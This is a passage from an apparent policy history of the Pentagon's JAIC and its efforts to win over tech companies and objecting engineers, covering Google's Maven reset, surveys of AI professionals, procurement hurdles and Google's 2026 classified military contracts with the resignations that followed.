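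The principles had little protection against a change of leadership either. The Pentagon reaffirmed them in 2021 and issued a plan of 64 tasks in 2022, leaving most of them to the services and agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. By February 2026 the department counted 378 uses of AI. The office meant to oversee responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

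The GAO still treats the five principles as part of the department's approach, but the AI strategy that the Pentagon issued in January 2026 does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy defines "responsible AI" as using models whose suppliers place no limits on lawful military uses. In 2020 the JAIC had used its contracts to spread the ethical principles. The 2026 strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, to stop AI companies from imposing their own restrictions.

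## Dealing with tech companies and with employees who objected

The JAIC needed companies to sign its contracts and engineers to do the work. The companies were easier to win over, and by late 2019 Google was offering to do more for the Pentagon. The engineers' views are harder to establish because the JAIC dealt mostly with their employers.

### Google's "reset"

In November 2019, about eight months after Google's work on Maven ended, Jack Shanahan appeared on a panel with Eric Schmidt and Google's Kent Walker. Schmidt said he wanted to "put to bed this notion" that Silicon Valley would not work with the military, according to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*.

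Shanahan said the need for transparency might be the biggest lesson of the Maven dispute. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said. He added that the government had been willing to talk, while Google had at first been reluctant to discuss its role. But the Pentagon had also agreed to the secrecy in the contract's terms on press releases.

More openness might have prevented some of the "wild stories" about Maven that Shanahan complained of, as quoted in FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. But it probably would not have prevented the protest, because employees signed the letter even though Google had publicly assured them that the work was non-offensive. Shanahan also said that some of Google's engineers on Maven felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues who criticized them for working with the Pentagon, so at least part of the opposition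 came from people who were not working on the project.

Walker said Google had pressed "the reset button" on Maven until it could write its own AI principles and set up internal reviews. He called this a decision about one "discrete contract." By then, Google was working with the JAIC on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation. It was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on detecting deepfakes and making AI less prone to unexpected failures. Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* reported that Walker described some of this as work on "national mission initiatives."

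Google still refused to work on weapons. Its JAIC projects closely resembled the military work it said in June 2018 it would continue, so they are weak evidence that the JAIC changed the company's mind. The JAIC contributed by having projects that Google could accept under its existing rules.

### Prototypes and contracts

The JAIC also relied on the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which already had an office in Silicon Valley and experience buying from companies there. The DIU would pay a company for a prototype and test it with part of the military. If it worked, the JAIC would help the rest of the military adopt it. This gave companies some hope that a small first contract would lead to a large market. But the JAIC did not control the military services' budgets, so it could not promise that they would buy the product.

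In July 2020 Mulchandani, the acting director, told reporters that the JAIC had contracts and work under way with "all of the major tech and AI companies," including Google. He had spent about 25 years in business and academia before joining the JAIC in 2019, and Breaking Defense wrote that he was better placed than Shanahan to make the JAIC's case to Silicon Valley.

His claim is plausible but hard to check, because "contracts and work" could mean anything from building a new AI system to renting out ordinary cloud computing. Walker's list supports the claim for Google. For the industry as a whole, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) cites an analysis of federal contract data from 2016 to 2020 that found no systemic divide between Silicon Valley and Washington. The paper also notes that Microsoft won the Pentagon's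 big cloud contract in October 2019 after refusing its employees' demands to withdraw.

None of this shows that every major AI company had a contract with the JAIC. Lists of main contractors could also omit companies that worked for the center, because a technology company can work under another firm's contract, as Google had done on Maven.

In June 2020 the JAIC gave Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that needed little persuading to work with the center, a contract worth up to $800 million over several years to support the center's warfighting initiative. It was the JAIC's largest known award from this period. The maximum was several times the JAIC's annual budget, though the center did not have to spend all of it.

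### The Fire Support Cognitive Assistant

The JAIC's turn to warfighting made it harder to persuade reluctant engineers. One of its new projects was the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which it was developing with an Army office and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. The software sorts incoming messages, such as requests from troops for artillery or air support.

Mulchandani said that a person handling these requests might have 10 to 15 active chat windows open at once. The assistant would use natural language processing, which lets computers work with ordinary written text, to condense the messages, put them into a standard structure and highlight the most important ones. Mulchandani stressed that a human would stay in control, because the person would read the result and decide what to do.

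He had a reasonable case. Someone reading 15 chat windows under pressure will miss things, and the troops asking for help may be under attack. Better-organized messages could get help to them sooner and might prevent a strike in the wrong place.

But an engineer who objected to Maven would have at least as much reason to refuse this work. Analysts could use Maven's alerts for many purposes, whereas a request for artillery fire is a request to shoot at something. The assistant could also influence a decision that a person makes. If its summary left out a warning about nearby civilians, the person reading it might approve a strike without knowing they were there. Good testing could show whether the software missed more than people do, but that would not satisfy someone who wanted no part in killing.

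Google promised not to build technology that would "directly facilitate" injury. A tool for processing requests for fire would be hard to reconcile with that promise, and Walker's account of Google's military work included nothing like such a tool.

### Meeting the objectors

Other Pentagon offices had the clearest direct contact with people who objected. Joshua Marcuse of the Defense Innovation Board said he had talked to engineers who were "up in arms" about military work. He told a roundtable in November 2018 that they worried the Pentagon would present a project as humanitarian and then use the technology for targeting or to violate people's privacy, according to Defense News' *Cultural divide* (2019). They had some reason to worry, because the JAIC's disaster-relief project shared software with Maven.

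Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defense company Anduril, suggested that Pentagon officials choose their words better and stop talking about "lethality." He thought that a few people in Silicon Valley would never work with the military and a few were eager to, while a "huge group" in between cared a lot about wording. Marcuse responded by warning against treating the problem as public relations, because these engineers would see through it.

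Michael Brown, the DIU's director, wanted people who were firmly against helping the military to hear its side, though he did not expect to change their minds. He promised to hold university events and small dinners to explain the Pentagon's goals.

The JAIC directed its outreach mainly at executives, at events like the panel with Walker and the 2018 meeting with nearly 400 companies. Shanahan also spoke to a Stanford class in 2020, but there is no sign that the JAIC's leaders ever met with the Google employees who had protested.

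That left much of the persuading to employers. Pivotal, a software company with 3,000 employees, had begun taking defense work, and its chief executive met every week with anyone who had concerns about a project. He explained why the company was doing it and then offered to move the employee to nonmilitary work. Reassignment respects the conscience of someone who does not want to build a particular system, but it would not have satisfied the Google employees who wanted their whole company out of "the business of war."

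The JAIC and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment hired RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to find out what engineers thought through a survey and focus groups. The Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, a request for permission to carry out the study, put the cost at $650,000 over 18 months and cited Google's withdrawal from Maven as a reason for it. The focus groups were to include about 30 software engineers and 40 students. The filing acknowledged that most existing commentary on the divide between civilian and military views rested on preconceptions or anecdotes.

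### What three surveys found

Three surveys from 2019 to 2021 suggest that most AI specialists in the United States were open to some military work, but that many objected to working on weapons.

Academic researchers were the most critical respondents. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 59 percent supported Google's decision to leave Maven and only 9 percent opposed it. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers' working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

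In the same survey, 31 percent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. People who say they would quit often stay. Only about a dozen Google employees resigned over Maven in 2018, although Maven was not an autonomous weapon. The survey is also a poor guide to opinion inside American companies, because it included researchers outside the United States and academics were more likely to respond than people in industry.

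Aiken and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, emailed a survey to about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020, and 160 people, or 4 percent, responded. About 38 percent of those who answered the question felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

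In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one imaginary Pentagon contract and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 18 (86 percent) were willing. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets that would make US soldiers more effective in battle, only 8 (42 percent) were. The groups were tiny, but the difference is still large, and it supports the JAIC's choice of disaster relief as an early project if the aim was to attract engineers.

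The Pentagon's ethical principles had less effect. A few months after the Pentagon adopted them, two-thirds of the respondents asked about the principles had never heard of them. After the researchers offered a link to the text, more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work on Pentagon projects, and almost all the rest said they were more willing. The principles therefore seem to have helped a little with people who learned about them.

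RAND's survey was the largest, with 1,178 responses, though its response rate was only 1.1 percent, according to CSET. It ran from December 2020 to April 2021 and covered engineers at major Silicon Valley companies, graduates of top computer science departments, and engineers at defense contractors. Most respondents were comfortable with many military uses of AI, including disaster relief and supply chains. But 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. Many were also concerned about AI that recommended lethal force and left the decision to a person, which counts against the JAIC's argument that human control should settle the matter.

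RAND also found that more than 75 percent of each group considered China and Russia serious threats to the United States, as Leishman reported. Pentagon officials often cited those threats when they appealed to the industry. In the CSET survey, though, only 9 percent of people with negative views of Pentagon work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 40 percent of those with positive views. Many objectors may have agreed with the Pentagon about China and still disliked what it wanted to build. Non-combat projects appealed to 45 percent of the people with negative views.

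The low response rates are a serious weakness, since people who ignored the emails may have had different views. Aiken and colleagues left defense out of one version of their invitation and got about the same response rate, which suggests that the topic did not discourage people from answering. All three surveys also predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are weak evidence of opinion today.

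Even if the surveys were accurate and three-quarters of AI professionals were positive or neutral, the Pentagon would still have had to worry that the others might revolt against their companies. Only a small minority of Google's workforce signed the letter against Maven, and that was enough to make the company leave.

### Money and paperwork

Michael Brown thought that economics deterred companies from working with the Pentagon more than ethics did. The Pentagon buys slowly and under unfamiliar rules, and it provides only a small share of the largest technology companies' revenue. Shanahan partly agreed. At the 2019 panel, he said far more people in the industry wanted to work with the Pentagon than the press sometimes suggested, but that "we don't make it easy for them."

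Andrew Bowne's doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023, published online in 2025), supports this view. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI companies, then interviewed some of them. He concluded that these companies found the Pentagon an attractive customer, even though its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles. They preferred contracts that were negotiable, came through quickly, and let them revise a product as they learned what the customer needed. Bowne recommended greater use of "other transactions," a flexible type of agreement that avoids many of the usual procurement rules.

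But Bowne asked business leaders, who may worry most about cost and delay, so his findings are less informative about the engineers they employ. Economics can't explain Google's exit from Maven, because the company gave up work that its sales team expected to grow.

The CSET survey suggests that Brown was right about only some people. Respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work often complained about security clearances and projects with too few resources. Only 6 percent of those who felt negative chose either of these as a drawback, while the great majority were uncomfortable with how the military might use their work. Faster contracts would therefore have helped the Pentagon with willing companies and engineers but done little to win over the objectors.

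### Google's classified work in 2026

In April 2026 hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The company signed an agreement anyway. The Pentagon, which the government now also calls the War Department, lists Google among eight companies whose AI it can use on classified networks. The contract says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One legal expert said Google would also have to remove safeguards that blocked a lawful use the government wanted. Refusing had become riskier since 2018. When the AI company Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain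 risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products.

The staff letter eventually gained about 1,000 signatures, and in May workers at the British offices of Google DeepMind, which builds the company's Gemini models, voted to unionize (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In July Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had fought the deal from inside, explained why he had left (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its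 AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Liguori had joined to work on electrical grids and did not want to help a company that would help kill people (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google defended its contracts. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees' influence and that Google had made organizing harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many motivated colleagues might leave, but that people early in their careers could replace them.
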